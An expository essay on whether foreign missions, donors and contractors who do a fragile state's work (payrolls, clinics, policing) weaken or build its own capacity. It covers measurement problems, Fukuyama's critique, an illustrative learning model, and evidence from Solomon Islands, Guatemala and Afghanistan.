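# Capacity Substitution and Capacity Building by Outside Administrators of Fragile States

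## What outside administrators do in fragile states, and how capacity is measured

A fragile state is one that cannot reliably provide security, basic services or administration in its territory. Outsiders often do part of the government's work in such states. Foreign missions, aid donors and the firms and charities they hire keep accounts, run clinics, draft budgets and advise ministers, and a few times the United Nations has governed a territory outright. *Restore or Reform* (2014), a review by the UN Development Programme, quotes a report of the Secretary-General that lists basic public administration and public finance among five areas where requests for help recur immediately after conflicts.

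Researchers disagree about how outside administration affects the state. Some think a government loses the ability to govern when others govern for it. Others think outside help gives a state time for a recovery that would not happen otherwise, and a third group doubts that outsiders build states at all. A sensible debate requires clearly defined terms and a way to tell whether a government has become more capable itself or is only relying on capable foreigners.

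### Capacity, substitution and building

State capacity is the ability of a government's own staff and institutions to carry out its functions without outside help. Capacity substitution means that outsiders perform a state function in place of the government's staff. Capacity building means that outsiders prepare the government's staff and institutions to perform the function alone. One person can do both, as when a foreign accountant closes the books every month but hands a little more of the job to a local deputy each time. Many aid agencies now write "capacity development" instead of "capacity building". Baser (2007), in *Provision of Technical Assistance Personnel in the Solomon Islands*, prefers "capacity development" because, in Baser's view, "building" wrongly suggests construction work.

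Political scientists' definitions of state capacity usually don't specify that a state must act without outside help. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) define it as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, which they list as defence, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. They divide it into extractive capacity (collecting taxes), coercive capacity (controlling territory) and administrative capacity (making policy and delivering services). Aid agencies draw up more practical lists. UNDP's *(Re)Building Core Government Functions in Fragile and Conflict Affected Settings* lists six functions, including managing public money and government employees.

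Capacity also exists at different levels. ECDPM's *Capacity Development in Fragile States*, which summarises a paper by the public-management scholar Derick Brinkerhoff, separates individuals, organizations and the environment in which they work. A monthly payroll depends on all three. Somebody has to settle who holds a government post, work out what the government owes each of them, check the total against the budget, send the money, and then compare the payments with the personnel files. A clerk can learn the software in a few weeks, but that skill leaves with the clerk. The routine belongs to the office. Ministries report hirings and deaths by a fixed date, a second person checks the list, and a new clerk inherits the procedure. The environment includes institutions, or rules that powerful people obey, such as a finance ministry's ceiling on posts that prevents a minister from adding three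 hundred supporters to the payroll.

Controlling the wage bill is hard after a war, for reasons that Blum and Rogger (2020) set out in *Public Service Reform in Post-Conflict Societies*. A finance ministry wants to hold down the wage bill, while other ministries want more staff and better pay for them. In a stable country, they negotiate this through the budget. After a war, a ministry may belong to a faction that could return to fighting, and the finance ministry has little bargaining power. Ministries in Timor-Leste responded to a tight ceiling by relying on temporary staff, and ministries in Liberia paid such staff from general allowance funds. Auditors cleaned up the payroll in Sierra Leone in 2008, but similar audits achieved less in Liberia and South Sudan because governments acted on only some of the findings or rehired people they had just dismissed. An outside expert could run the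 payroll flawlessly for three years without solving the underlying political problem.

### How far outsiders replace the state

Training is the lightest form of involvement, and officials return to the same jobs afterward. Lucas (2014), in *Capacity development at the national level in fragile and conflict-affected states*, reviews the guidance and finds wide agreement that training supplies technical skills but does not change an organization by itself. Advisers are more involved. They counsel officials but have no formal authority, so they cannot authorize payments or give orders. Training and advice both count as technical assistance, which is aid in the form of expert staff, advice and training instead of money or goods. According to Lucas, about a quarter of all official aid over fifty years has gone to expert staff.

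Donors may also pay nationals to do government work on better terms than regular civil servants get. When there are many of these people, they amount to a second civil service. A project implementation unit is a separately staffed office, inside or outside a ministry, that manages a donor's project. In contracting out, an NGO or a firm delivers a whole public service, such as primary health care, under a contract with a ministry or donor. Boyce (2010), in *Aid and Fiscal Capacity Building in Post-Conflict Countries*, calls the NGOs and contractors that work alongside a government a "dual public sector". Boyce grants that bypassing the state makes sense in some emergencies, but remarks that the "short run" donors invoke can last a long time.

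An in-line official is a foreigner who holds a post in the host government and exercises its powers, as some Australians and New Zealanders did in Solomon Islands after 2003. A transitional administration, in which outsiders are the government, is at the far end of the range. The United Nations administered Kosovo directly from 1999 and passed powers to local institutions in stages until 2008. After most senior officials of the Indonesian occupation fled East Timor, a UN mission held legislative and executive power there from 1999 until independence in 2002.

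The payroll looks different under each arrangement. The entries below describe the ordinary case.

| Form | Who decides on posts and pay | Who does the monthly work | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The ministry | The ministry's clerks | Clerks who took the course, while they stay |
| Advice | The ministry, after hearing the adviser | The clerks, or the adviser if clerks are short | The clerks, if the adviser lets them do it |
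| Donor-paid nationals | The ministry, though the donor sets these employees' own pay | The donor-paid nationals | The same people, who may leave when the grant ends |
| Project unit | The unit's manager, under the donor's rules | The unit's staff | The unit's staff |
| Contracted service | The NGO or firm, within its contract | The NGO or firm, which pays its own nurses | The NGO or firm |
| In-line official | The foreign official, under a minister | Regular clerks, whom the official supervises | Clerks learn the routine; no national practises approving or refusing |
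| Transitional administration | The mission | Mission staff and the nationals they hire | Junior nationals, mostly |

People tend to learn the work they do. Making decisions is a separate skill, which nationals may not learn even when they do all of the clerical work. In a finance ministry, for example, somebody has to get used to telling a minister no.

The order is only rough. An in-line official exercises the powers of the state but is not necessarily more intrusive than the manager of a project unit, because the official answers to a local superior, while the manager may answer mainly to a donor. Baser found that some permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head ministries) preferred in-line foreigners because they had more control over them than over advisers. Baser attributes the confused accountability to how foreign experts are paid. When Peter the Great hired western European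 craftsmen to help build St Petersburg, he paid them directly. Under aid, a donor pays for the expert's work for the government, so the expert answers to both.

Job titles don't reliably show what outside administrators do either. In Baser's account, many advisers took on line work because there were too few national staff to do it, and their jobs became hard to distinguish from those of in-line officials. When that happens, nationals' existing skills can go unused.

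### Doing, direct and indirect

Because titles mislead, Baser sorts outsiders' work by how they expect local capacity to develop. In the approach Baser calls "doing", the outsider takes charge, gets the result and hopes that nationals will pick up the skill through exposure to the work. In a payroll office, for example, the foreign expert runs the payroll. Doing usually means bypassing country systems (the government's own budget, procurement, payroll and audit procedures).

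Under a "direct" approach, the outsider designs how nationals are supposed to learn. For example, an expert writes a new payroll procedure and draws up a training schedule, consulting the clerks but keeping control until a handover. Under an "indirect" approach, the outsider helps the clerks try remedies for a problem they themselves want to fix, such as pay that reaches teachers in remote districts three months late. The clerks stay in charge, even when they make mistakes. Baser adds a "hands off" option, in which a donor pays for results that an independent auditor has confirmed and otherwise does not intervene.

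The "doing" approach is substitution, more or less by definition. The direct and indirect approaches both aim to build capacity, but they rest on different assumptions about whether people can learn to run an office that somebody else designed. Baser thinks commitment comes from involvement, and wanted the Solomon Islands mission to move faster towards indirect work once the emergency had passed. But Baser also concedes that local capacity was so thin that advisers who only assisted would have achieved very little, and that the Australian government made tangible results a condition of further funding. ECDPM describes the same problem as a trade-off between exercising capacity and building it. Baser's team developed the scheme for a single country after interviewing more than ninety people, so it is better at describing programmes than at predicting which will have lasting results.

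### Measuring capacity

Suppose that a ministry's performance, P, is the sum of what its own staff could manage alone, C, and what outsiders contribute, S:

P = C + S

State capacity is C, but nearly every available measure is of P. When foreign experts arrive, S rises at once and the ministry's results improve, whatever is happening to C. A good score during an intervention is therefore weak evidence about C. The formula is too simple in one respect, because the outsiders' presence may itself raise or lower C over time, and the dispute is about that effect.

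Expert ratings are the most common measure in academic work. A popular one is the bureaucratic-quality rating in the *International Country Risk Guide*, a commercial product for which analysts grade each country. Hanson and Sigman report the criticism that these analysts may be grading the economy instead of the bureaucracy, but they use the rating because few others cover so many countries. They combine it with twenty more indicators for the years 1960 to 2015. When they tried to recover separate extractive, coercive and administrative dimensions from the data, only a model with a single dimension gave stable results. Their index can therefore rank states, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the clerks in one treasury have learned their jobs. An analyst who hears that salaries now arrive on time will also presumably raise the bureaucracy's rating, whether the government or an outside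 administrator pays them.

Tax revenue is an attractive measure of state capacity because it is a number, but total tax as a share of national income is a noisy indicator. A capable state may choose to tax lightly, and customs duties are easy to collect even for a weak state. Hanson and Sigman therefore also look at the share of tax that comes from income taxes, which require records and enforcement. Countries can rank differently on revenue than on other measures. *Strengthening Public Financial Management in Postconflict Countries* (Fritz, Hedger and Fialho Lopes, 2011) compared eight cases for the World Bank. Afghanistan raised domestic revenue of 6.9 percent of GDP in 2008 and Tajikistan 20.5 percent, yet the study rated Afghanistan's progress in managing public money "substantial" and Tajikistan's "limited". Researchers sometimes use infant mortality or school enrolment instead, but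 those figures depend heavily on a country's wealth and improve just as much when an NGO, rather than the state, provides the services.

The ratings of progress in that study rest largely on scores from Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA), a standard assessment in which reviewers grade a government's budgeting, accounting, payroll, procurement and audit. PEFA is far more detailed than an expert's overall impression, but the reviewers are still grading P. Kosovo had the best audit score of the eight, and its chief auditor's post was still an international one after independence. Sierra Leone was in the top group for overall progress, and local technical assistants, whom donors paid and who were not civil servants, had become a majority of the professional staff in its finance ministry. Fritz and colleagues judged that these assistants had not been effective at passing their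 skills to regular civil servants. They thought the handover to local staff had gone relatively well in Kosovo, but the PEFA scores did not reflect this difference between the two countries.

Governments usually track localization, the replacement of foreign officials by nationals, by the share of posts that nationals hold. This seems to be a more relevant measure, but it can miss dependence on donors. In Sierra Leone, donors were paying most of the finance ministry's professionals, but because the technical assistants were local, a headcount by nationality would have shown a ministry staffed by nationals. The count also misses cases where an adviser does the work and a national holds the title.

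Missions' own indicators tend to measure what is easy to count. The framework in Solomon Islands relied on measures such as workplans, users of the computer system and numbers of people trained. Baser complains that the qualities a state most needs, such as an organization's ability to survive a bad period, are the hardest to measure, and that ambitious staff will put their effort into what the indicators measure.

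The remaining measure is performance after exit, when S falls to zero and only C remains. It is the only measure that matches the definition, but it comes too late to guide the people running the programme, and other conditions rarely stay constant when outsiders leave. Afghanistan had a partial test. The World Bank's *Afghanistan* (2008) reported that 18 of 28 indicators had improved between June 2005 and December 2007, and that the ratings were better than the average for low-income countries. Many technical advisers left in 2015. PEFA's *Afghanistan 2018* (2018) found that a quarter of the indicators had fallen since 2013, while 11 percent had risen. It also reported that the advisers' departure had left gaps, particularly in ministries other than finance.

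The fall in scores is roughly what one would expect if the advisers had been doing the work. But in the same years, a presidential election was followed by long delays in forming a cabinet, and foreign forces handed over security to Afghan forces. The reviewers also considered the 2013 scores over-optimistic, so some of the fall may be a correction. The reviewers did not estimate the advisers' share of the fall, and I would not either.

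The Afghan payroll is a smaller example of the same difficulty. Blum and Rogger credit the country's Verified Payroll Program with automating wage payments and securing central control over public employment. PEFA's reviewers, who looked at 2014 to 2016, called payroll controls a major weakness because no system linked personnel records to payments. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a treasury can send salaries to the bank automatically every month without having a reliable way to check who is on the list.

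## The case that doing a state's work weakens it

Critics of capacity substitution usually grant that it works in the short run, since clinics open and salaries arrive. They object that the ministry may end up less able to run clinics than it was before the outsiders came.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the argument its best-known form in *State-Building* (2004). Donors want a government to get better at providing irrigation, schooling or health care, and they also want people to have those services now. Fukuyama argues that donors cannot pursue both goals at once, though many believe they can. He writes that outsiders who deliver services themselves "almost always" leave the local government less able to do so after the programme ends. *Revenge of the Power Mongers* (2005), a hostile review in The Mises Review, quotes the passage at length.

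Presenting the book in May 2004, Fukuyama used AIDS treatment as an example. A donor could work through the national health service, but if that service is corrupt and short of administrators, the first antiretroviral drugs may take ten years to reach the field. So the donor sets up its own well-funded programme, which bypasses local institutions and pays salaries that draw people away from them. Fukuyama blames contradictory motives, not bad intentions. Each year the donor has good reason to put treatment first, because patients would die while the health service recovered, so building the service never becomes the priority.

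Fukuyama goes further in the book's opening chapter, *The Missing Dimension of Stateness* (2004), and calls outsiders complicit in destroying institutional capacity in many developing countries. The remedy would be for donors to put building capacity ahead of providing services, but he doubts that most donors' incentives will allow it. A donor can report how many patients it treated this year, but not how well a district health office will manage without help in ten years. A UN mission that governs a territory faces a similar problem, because using foreign staff is often the quickest way to fulfil its mandate competently.

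Fukuyama expects outsiders to be more useful in some institutions than in others. A central bank makes few decisions, and bad ones cause visible inflation, so Fukuyama thinks ten economists with doctorates could set up a competent one almost anywhere. A school system makes hundreds of thousands of decisions in many places, with results that are hard to measure, and outsiders have little transferable knowledge about how to run it. If that is right, the conflict between providing services and building capacity is sharpest in health and education, where demand for immediate help is also high.

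### Four ways to lose capacity

A government can lose capacity because its staff leave for better-paid work with outsiders, because the officials who stay lose practice, because officials start answering to donors instead of citizens, or because rulers no longer need to raise taxes. Critics often treat these as one claim, but some could be true and others false.

The most familiar claim is that aid agencies draw skilled staff away from the government. They need local accountants, managers and interpreters, and the people who can do those jobs often work for the state. Researchers call this movement within a country internal brain drain. In *Nation-Building 101* (2004), Fukuyama quotes the human-rights scholar Michael Ignatieff as saying that what the international community calls "capacity building" is often "capacity sucking-out". Fukuyama also repeats Ignatieff's story that his driver in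 Afghanistan earned ten times the average salary of a government minister. This is a second-hand anecdote about one person's wage, and it does not show how many skilled staff left the government. Some of the people whom donors hire also stay in government offices, as donor-paid Afghans did in Kabul's ministries, so the government keeps their labour until the grant ends.

Ghani, Lockhart and Carnahan (2005), in *Closing the Sovereignty Gap*, describe the same drain from a government's side. Ashraf Ghani had been Afghanistan's finance minister from 2002 to 2004, and the other two had advised its government. They argue that when the aid system moves core services from the state to UN agencies, bilateral donors and NGOs, it creates parallel bureaucracies that take capacity from the government. Their account calls for some caution because a finance minister has an interest in seeing aid money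 pass through the treasury, though Ghani had also seen the problem firsthand.

Officials can lose capacity without changing jobs. If a foreign team runs the payroll for five years, the clerks forget procedures, new clerks never learn them, and the ministry's rules fall out of use. Ghani and colleagues add that donors' conflicting procurement rules and reporting arrangements divert energy from core management. A clerk may therefore get more practice in filling out six donors' forms than in keeping the government's accounts.

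Politicians also need practice, especially at compromise. In Bosnia after the 1995 peace agreement, an international High Representative could overturn election results and dismiss officials. Fukuyama said in 2004 that if the outsiders left the next day, Bosnia would have no institutions able to run the country. Local parties might not learn to compromise when a foreigner will settle the matter anyway. But Bosnia is weak evidence that lack of practice is the cause. As Fukuyama notes, the outsiders would also leave behind the intractable political problems that had brought them there, and those problems could have prevented compromise under any arrangement.

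The argument about accountability is that voters can punish a minister for a bad clinic if the minister runs it, but they can't punish an NGO whose money comes from abroad. Ghani, Lockhart and Carnahan (2006), in *An Agenda for State-Building in the Twenty-First Century*, complain that UN agencies and NGOs in Afghanistan refused to publish their accounts and audit reports, despite repeated requests from the government. Without those records, neither Afghan voters nor ministers could check how these organizations were spending public money on public services.

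Donors can also get used to the arrangement. *Aid Dependence and Governance* (2000) treats government in aid-dependent countries as a game among officials and politicians, groups in society, and donors. All claim to want better governance, but long dependence on aid gives both donors and governments reasons to keep the rules of their relationship unchanged. For example, a minister gets clinics without a budget fight, while a donor gets results to report. In *Making States Work* (2004), Chesterman, Ignatieff and Thakur warn outsiders not to "confiscate or monopolize political responsibility", even where only outsiders have the resources to help.

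A ruler who depends on taxes needs an administration to register businesses, assess what they owe, inspect their books and deal with people who object to paying. Taxpayers may then demand something in return. If foreigners pay for the schools and the police, a ruler can put off all of this. Ghani and colleagues hold that no state is sovereign while it relies on outside money for its ongoing operations, and they propose the ratio of domestic revenue to foreign aid in the budget as a simple measure of sovereignty.

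The ratio is a much better measure of dependence than of capacity. If a government collects $100 million in taxes and receives $300 million in aid, the ratio is one to three. If donors then cut their aid to $100 million, the ratio rises to one to one, although the tax office is no more competent than before. Oil money can also raise domestic revenue while making a ruler less dependent on taxpayers. Ghani and colleagues are aware of this, and suggest also looking at the number of taxpayers and the share of revenue from extractive industries.

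### An illustrative model

A small model makes the claims about staff and practice more precise. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let K be the share of a function's tasks that the government's own staff can do alone, such as the steps in running a payroll. Each year the government loses a fraction d of that capacity, because people leave or forget. Staff also learn. They take part in a share p of the tasks, and L is the rate at which they would master unfamiliar tasks if they took part in everything. The change in capacity each year is then

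change in K = L·p·(1 − K) − d·K

The term (1 − K) is there because staff can only learn what they do not already know. Capacity stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

K = L·p / (d + L·p)

Let L be 0.3 and d be 0.1. If staff take part in every task, so p is 1, capacity settles at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If outsiders take over most of the work and p falls to 0.2, capacity settles at 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. If the outsiders also hire away enough people to double d to 0.2, capacity settles at 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23.

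| Situation | p | d | Where K settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take part in every task | 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Outsiders do most of the work | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Outsiders do most of the work and hire staff away | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| The function has almost stopped and no outsiders come | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The decline is gradual. A payroll office that starts with a capacity of 0.75 and loses most of its work to outsiders still has a little over 0.5 after five years. Salaries may arrive on time throughout, so the people running the programme could easily miss the decline.

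In this model, the mere presence of foreigners does no harm. An adviser who sits beside the clerks while they run the payroll leaves p at 1 and may raise L by teaching them. Teaching can in principle also make up for lost practice, but with p at 0.2, L would have to rise fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5, to bring capacity back to 0.75. Much of the disagreement about substitution is about whether outsiders who do the work themselves can teach that well.

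The formula describes skill rather than willingness, so it leaves out accountability and taxation. They could still affect p. A ruler has little reason to ask for the work back while a donor provides free clinics, nor does the donor have much reason to offer it if the results are good.

### When the work has already stopped

The model supports the critics least where a function has collapsed, because they compare a ministry whose staff do a fifth of the work with one whose staff do all of it. If nobody is running a payroll, clerks have nothing to practise on, and p is close to zero even without outsiders. With p at 0.02, capacity settles at about 0.06. Outsiders who left the clerks even a fifth of the tasks would raise capacity to more than six times that level.

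After the violence of 1999, East Timor had only about sixty lawyers and thirty-five doctors. Chesterman and colleagues otherwise want local people in charge, but they concede that this may be impossible in the short term where institutions "simply do not exist". In such cases, they think outsiders should admit that local ownership is the goal rather than the method.

Critics can reply that outsiders are too quick to conclude that a state has collapsed. Ghani and colleagues object to the common claim that nothing is left and everything must start from scratch, and want any strategy to begin with an inventory of the people and institutions that remain. In the model, outsiders who assume that p is 0.02 when it is 0.5 will do damage while believing they are helping. Chesterman and colleagues also observe that state collapse rarely leaves a power vacuum, and that armed groups and other non-state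 actors sometimes provide schooling and medical care. This second observation is a weaker reply than it may seem, because a clinic run by a militia gives the health ministry's staff no practice.

Accepting the critics' diagnosis does not settle when outsiders should leave, either. In *We Shouldn't Rush Reconstruction in Iraq* (2003), Fukuyama granted that outsiders could crowd out local efforts and create dependency, but he still opposed a hasty transfer of authority. He expected a new Iraqi government to be administratively weak, corrupt and divided, and feared that the United States would use talk of self-reliance to excuse leaving a mess. Yet in *Building Democracy After Conflict*, he concludes that small missions with an early transition to local control will work best. He gives no rule for telling in advance whether an early transition would be a hasty one.

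Ghani and colleagues accept some substitution. They count "direct administrator" and "substitute provider of services" among the legitimate roles for outsiders, provided that the role follows from a plan for building the state and has a clear exit. They want donors to put their money through the government's budget and to follow procurement rules once both sides have agreed on them. In return, the government would commit to raising more revenue. Under this arrangement, officials would do more of the work even while foreigners paid for much of it.

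### What would count against the argument

Fukuyama's "almost always" is a strong empirical claim that examples of dependent governments cannot establish. Donors tend to go around governments that are already weak, so weak government and outside provision would often occur together even if outside provision did not cause the weakness. Fukuyama points out that foreign aid amounts to about 10 percent of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, and that some states there have less competent administrations than at independence. But The Mises Review notes that his book also describes rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, and a president who steals much of a country's wealth can ruin its administration even if donors never bypass it.

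The best test would compare governments or districts that began with similar capacity, some where outsiders took over the work and some where they left it to officials. Researchers would then measure how each group performed after the outsiders left. If the places where outsiders had taken over did as well as the others, or better, the general claim that substitution weakens states would be wrong. Good services during the programme would not count against the claim, because critics expect them. Critics would also have to say beforehand how much time to allow for recovery after the handover. Otherwise they could blame any later failure on substitution, while its defenders could blame it on the outsiders leaving too soon.

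Evidence against one of these mechanisms would not refute the others. Poaching does little lasting harm if ministries quickly replace the people they lose, or if those people return with better skills. Knack and Rahman have looked for the effects of poaching in data from many countries. The claim about practice would be weaker if clerks who had mostly watched foreigners work could take over without a drop in performance. The accountability argument would be weaker if voters held ministers responsible for clinics run by NGOs, and the tax argument would be weaker if governments that received more aid, for reasons unrelated to their own tax efforts, later built better tax offices.

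Recent changes in aid provide a rough test of this argument. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Terry 2026) reports that the United States has effectively closed its aid agency, USAID, and is bypassing NGOs to give money directly to governments on a scale previously seen only in security agreements. If the critics are right, ministries that receive this money should keep more of their skilled staff and gain practice over the next several years. But several European countries are cutting aid at the same time, and a ministry that loses half its money may get worse at its job even if its officials get more practice.

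## The case for outsiders doing the work while a state cannot

Defenders of substitution start with people who need a vaccine, a salary or a court before the ministry can provide one, while critics are mainly concerned with the ministry's condition years after the outsiders leave. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) reports that in the early 2000s an international partnership immunized about half of Sierra Leone's children while the country was still at war. Many of those children could not have waited ten years for a working health ministry.

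The economist Paul Collier (2012), in *How to Spend it*, observes that the countries most in need of aid are often those whose governments are least able to use it. In Chad, a survey tracking public money found that only 1 percent of what the finance ministry released for rural clinics reached them. A donor who insists on using that system in order to strengthen it will treat very few patients, and clinic staff who receive no money get little practice in running clinics. Batley (2010) holds that insisting that the state provide services directly "makes no sense" where it has very little ability to do so.

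Practice inside a failing ministry may have little value. Collier (2009), in *Rethinking the Provision of Public Services in Post-Conflict States*, cites survey evidence that newly trained Ethiopian nurses start with a strong sense of public duty, then lose it within three years in clinics where their older colleagues put themselves first. Each nurse has little reason to work harder while the others do not, so a pay rise alone may only make a bad service more expensive. The illustrative model of lost practice assumes that people learn to do the work well by taking part in it, but in such a clinic they may learn to neglect it.

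Where a state is close to collapse, Collier wants donors to provide "life support", which means money for the budget and enough foreign administrators to control all public spending at once. He says their main task would be to substitute for local capacity, so that politicians could not loot the money in the meantime.

### Delegation by treaty

Defenders still have to explain why foreigners would succeed where a government has failed. In *Governance Delegation Agreements* (2014), the political scientist Aila Matanock studies treaties that give an outside government or organization legal authority over some of a state's functions for a fixed term. The outsiders can overrule local officials under full delegation and share decisions with them under partial delegation.

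These treaties are rare because both sides have to want them. The outsider usually fears that some problem, such as drug smuggling or terrorism, will cross borders. The host's leaders are losing power because they can no longer enforce the law or pay for what keeps them in office. They give up as little authority as they can, so only the leaders of very weak states agree to full delegation.

Consent matters because the outsiders do not have to fight their way in, and because ratification requires the support of enough local politicians. The treaty also commits money and staff in advance. But the bargaining needed to win that consent limits what the mission may do. Prosecuting one gang leader is fairly simple because a small team can do most of the work, but lowering a country's murder rate is complex because police, prosecutors, judges and prisons must all do their part. A mission that needs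 local agreement at every step will struggle to coordinate them. Matanock therefore expects partial delegation to work only for simple tasks and full delegation to work for complex ones too. If so, the weakest states should get the most effective missions.

Matanock tested this on three missions, counting as success what each achieved while it was active.

| Mission | Authority | Results during the mission |
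|---|---|---|
| Solomon Islands, from 2003 | Full: an Australian-led mission took over most police, justice and treasury work | Homicides fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004, and child mortality began to fall |
| Papua New Guinea, from 2005 | Partial: Australians shared decisions with local officials | Some successful prosecutions, but no sharp fall in homicides or child mortality |
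| Guatemala, from 2007 | Partial: a UN-backed commission investigated crimes and joined Guatemalan prosecutors in court | Convictions in 7 of the 11 cases it co-prosecuted, against a usual rate below 10 percent, but no clear effect on homicides by 2011 |

The results fit the prediction, but the missions differed in resources as well as authority. The Solomon Islands mission brought over 2,000 people to a country of less than half a million. Papua New Guinea had almost six million people, and Australia scaled back its plans there after the courts rejected legal immunity for its staff. The comparison can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of having far more personnel and money.

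The fall in homicides in Solomon Islands also coincides with a change of source, since the rates up to 2003 come from the national statistics office and the later ones from the United Nations. Matanock checked the later rates against national population figures and considers the two series comparable. Australia had refused a request for help in 2000 and agreed only after active fighting had died down. The case studies in Matanock's earlier paper, *Learning to Share*, suggested that budget crises lead to such agreements, while violence close to civil war deters outsiders. Some of the fall might therefore have happened anyway. But a drop of three quarters in one year, followed by four more years of low rates, is hard to explain without the mission.

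Guatemala has since become a difficult case for the theory, because the commission there had only partial authority yet appears to have helped with a complex task, lowering the murder rate. Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2023), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution*, attribute a sustained reduction in murders to the commission's work with Guatemalan law enforcement. The Monkey Cage's *Central Americans are fleeing violence. Guatemala's judicial reform model could help* (2018) describes an analysis that reached the same conclusion by comparing Guatemala with a group of other countries. Income per head, household consumption and infant mortality showed no change that might explain the fall. Matanock's homicide figures ended in 2011, so the commission may have needed more time to have an effect. That would support outside help in general but weaken the argument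 that outsiders must take over.

Matanock also studied civil wars that paused between 1990 and 2003, matching fifteen cases in which UN peacekeepers came with the host government's consent to fifteen similar cases without such a mission. War returned in four of the cases with consent-based missions (27 percent) and nine of those without (60 percent). The difference is large, but it depends on a few judgments about which missions count as consent-based. With other researchers' classifications of Bosnia, Liberia and Tajikistan, the pattern remains but is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17). The sample is also too small to separate full from partial delegation, so it does not test the claim about complex tasks.

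### Governments that say yes

A government that invites peacekeepers may already have decided to stop fighting. Matanock's matching accounts for how weak the state was and how much foreign powers cared about it, but a ruler's intentions are harder to match on.

Missions that outsiders impose seem to do worse than invited ones. Lake and Fariss (2014), in *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, compared states under international trusteeship with similar states and found no gain in capacity. Krasner and Risse attribute much of the contrast to consent. But Lake and Fariss measured public services, while Matanock measured whether war returned. Matanock also found lower infant mortality under consent-based missions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between invited and imposed missions may therefore come partly from differences in what the studies measured.

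Consent is also a matter of degree. In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, Ciorciari finds that governments often give it in a crisis or under heavy foreign pressure, and that leaders can withdraw it once they feel stronger.

Defenders can reply that they recommend sending missions only where governments want them. This is a fair answer, but it offers little to people whose rulers refuse. The Center for Global Development's *A Better Way for International Actors to Support Fragile States* favours more delegation and argues that a weak state has already lost much of the sovereignty it would be sharing. It also concedes that predatory regimes will have no interest in such a deal.

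### Which tasks outsiders can do

Krasner and Risse propose three conditions for success. People whose cooperation matters must accept the outsiders as legitimate. If they do, a simple task needs little more. A complex task also needs a well-designed institution, with enough money, precise rules, independent monitoring and room to adapt to local conditions.

Complexity here means the number of separate interventions a task requires and the number of organizations that have to coordinate. A one-dose vaccine needs one visit by one organization. Tuberculosis treatment takes months, but a single provider can manage it. In central Somalia, which had had almost no state for two decades, outsiders still treated tuberculosis and distributed bednets against malaria. Treatment for AIDS is more complex, and it succeeded only in Somaliland, which had some government to work with. In Puntland and the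 southeast, it could not succeed because powerful people and much of the public rejected any engagement with the disease.

Legitimacy is the weakest part of this scheme because people tend to approve of missions that work. Krasner and Risse try to avoid circular reasoning by counting the trust people place in outsiders before the results come in, but they also expect good results to raise legitimacy over time. An analyst who assesses legitimacy only after a project fails can nearly always conclude that there was too little.

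The scheme supports substitution in vaccination much more than in government as a whole. Krasner and Risse class all state-building as complex and say that wholesale attempts from outside almost never succeed, though Solomon Islands is an exception. But they report that, except in the most capable and most completely failed states, state capacity is a poor guide to the quality of services. They want donors to stop treating Denmark as the goal for every country. Risse and Stollenwerk (2018) add that a narrow focus on building states can strengthen predatory institutions. If people can have decent services for decades under a weak state, leaving a health ministry no stronger is a smaller failure than Fukuyama thinks. The argument is less persuasive for taxation or criminal justice, which a charity can't easily take over.

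### After the mission

In Solomon Islands, the outsiders had replaced almost the entire police, justice and treasury systems, so the fall in crime is mostly evidence about the outsiders' own performance. Matanock says the long-term effects are unknown.

Guatemala's commission closed in 2019. Its staff had to win a new mandate every two years, sometimes from presidents who were themselves under investigation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons From Guatemala's Commission Against Impunity*. IBI Consultants, a firm critical of the commission, found only fragmentary evidence that it had improved the general abilities of the police or prosecutors, and put the share of crimes that went unpunished at 98 percent in 2018, about the same as in 2002. That is a harsh test for a body that handled a few hundred cases, but a high conviction rate in those cases is weak evidence of what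 ordinary prosecutors could do without foreign colleagues. Ciorciari studied six prominent ventures, including Guatemala's, and concluded that such arrangements can provide important stopgap services but generally struggle to achieve deep reform.

Defenders can reasonably argue that outside help is valuable even as a stopgap. If the Solomon Islands figures are right, roughly sixty fewer people were killed in 2004 than would have been at the previous year's rate, and those lives count even if the police force later declined. Defenders can also point to cases where outside help left skills behind. Blum and Rogger report that by 2015 civil servants largely ran Afghanistan's treasury department, while its budget department still depended almost entirely on donor-paid nationals. The treasury's head was a civil servant who invested in training staff, and its new systems built on accounting practices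 the staff already knew.

### Collier's service authority

Collier proposes to solve the problem of exit with an organization that never has to leave. A health ministry usually plans the service, allocates the money, runs the clinics and judges the results. Collier would divide these jobs. The ministry would set policy and keep its existing clinics, while a new public agency outside the civil service would pay churches, NGOs, firms or local governments to run additional ones. Collier has called this agency a public service authority, an independent service authority and an independent public service agency. Donors and civic groups would hold a minority of seats on its board.

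The agency would spend most of its resources on measuring providers' performance and would move money from worse providers to better ones. Suppose two NGOs receive $1 million each, and one treats 100,000 patients while the other treats 50,000. If costs per patient stay the same, moving $500,000 to the more efficient NGO raises the total from 150,000 patients to 175,000, even though neither NGO has improved. Donors' money would pass through the government's budget, and the clinics would carry the government's name beside the provider's, so that citizens could see the state doing something for them.

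The precedent for the new agency is the independent revenue authority, a tax agency that many African governments set up outside the civil service. Collier calls the results mixed, but good enough for governments to keep these agencies. But measuring a clinic's performance is harder than counting tax receipts. Collier says that post-conflict governments don't produce the information needed to judge services, and that donors lack the capacity to monitor them. The new agency would also offer higher pay than the civil service, so it could hire away the ministry's best accountants.

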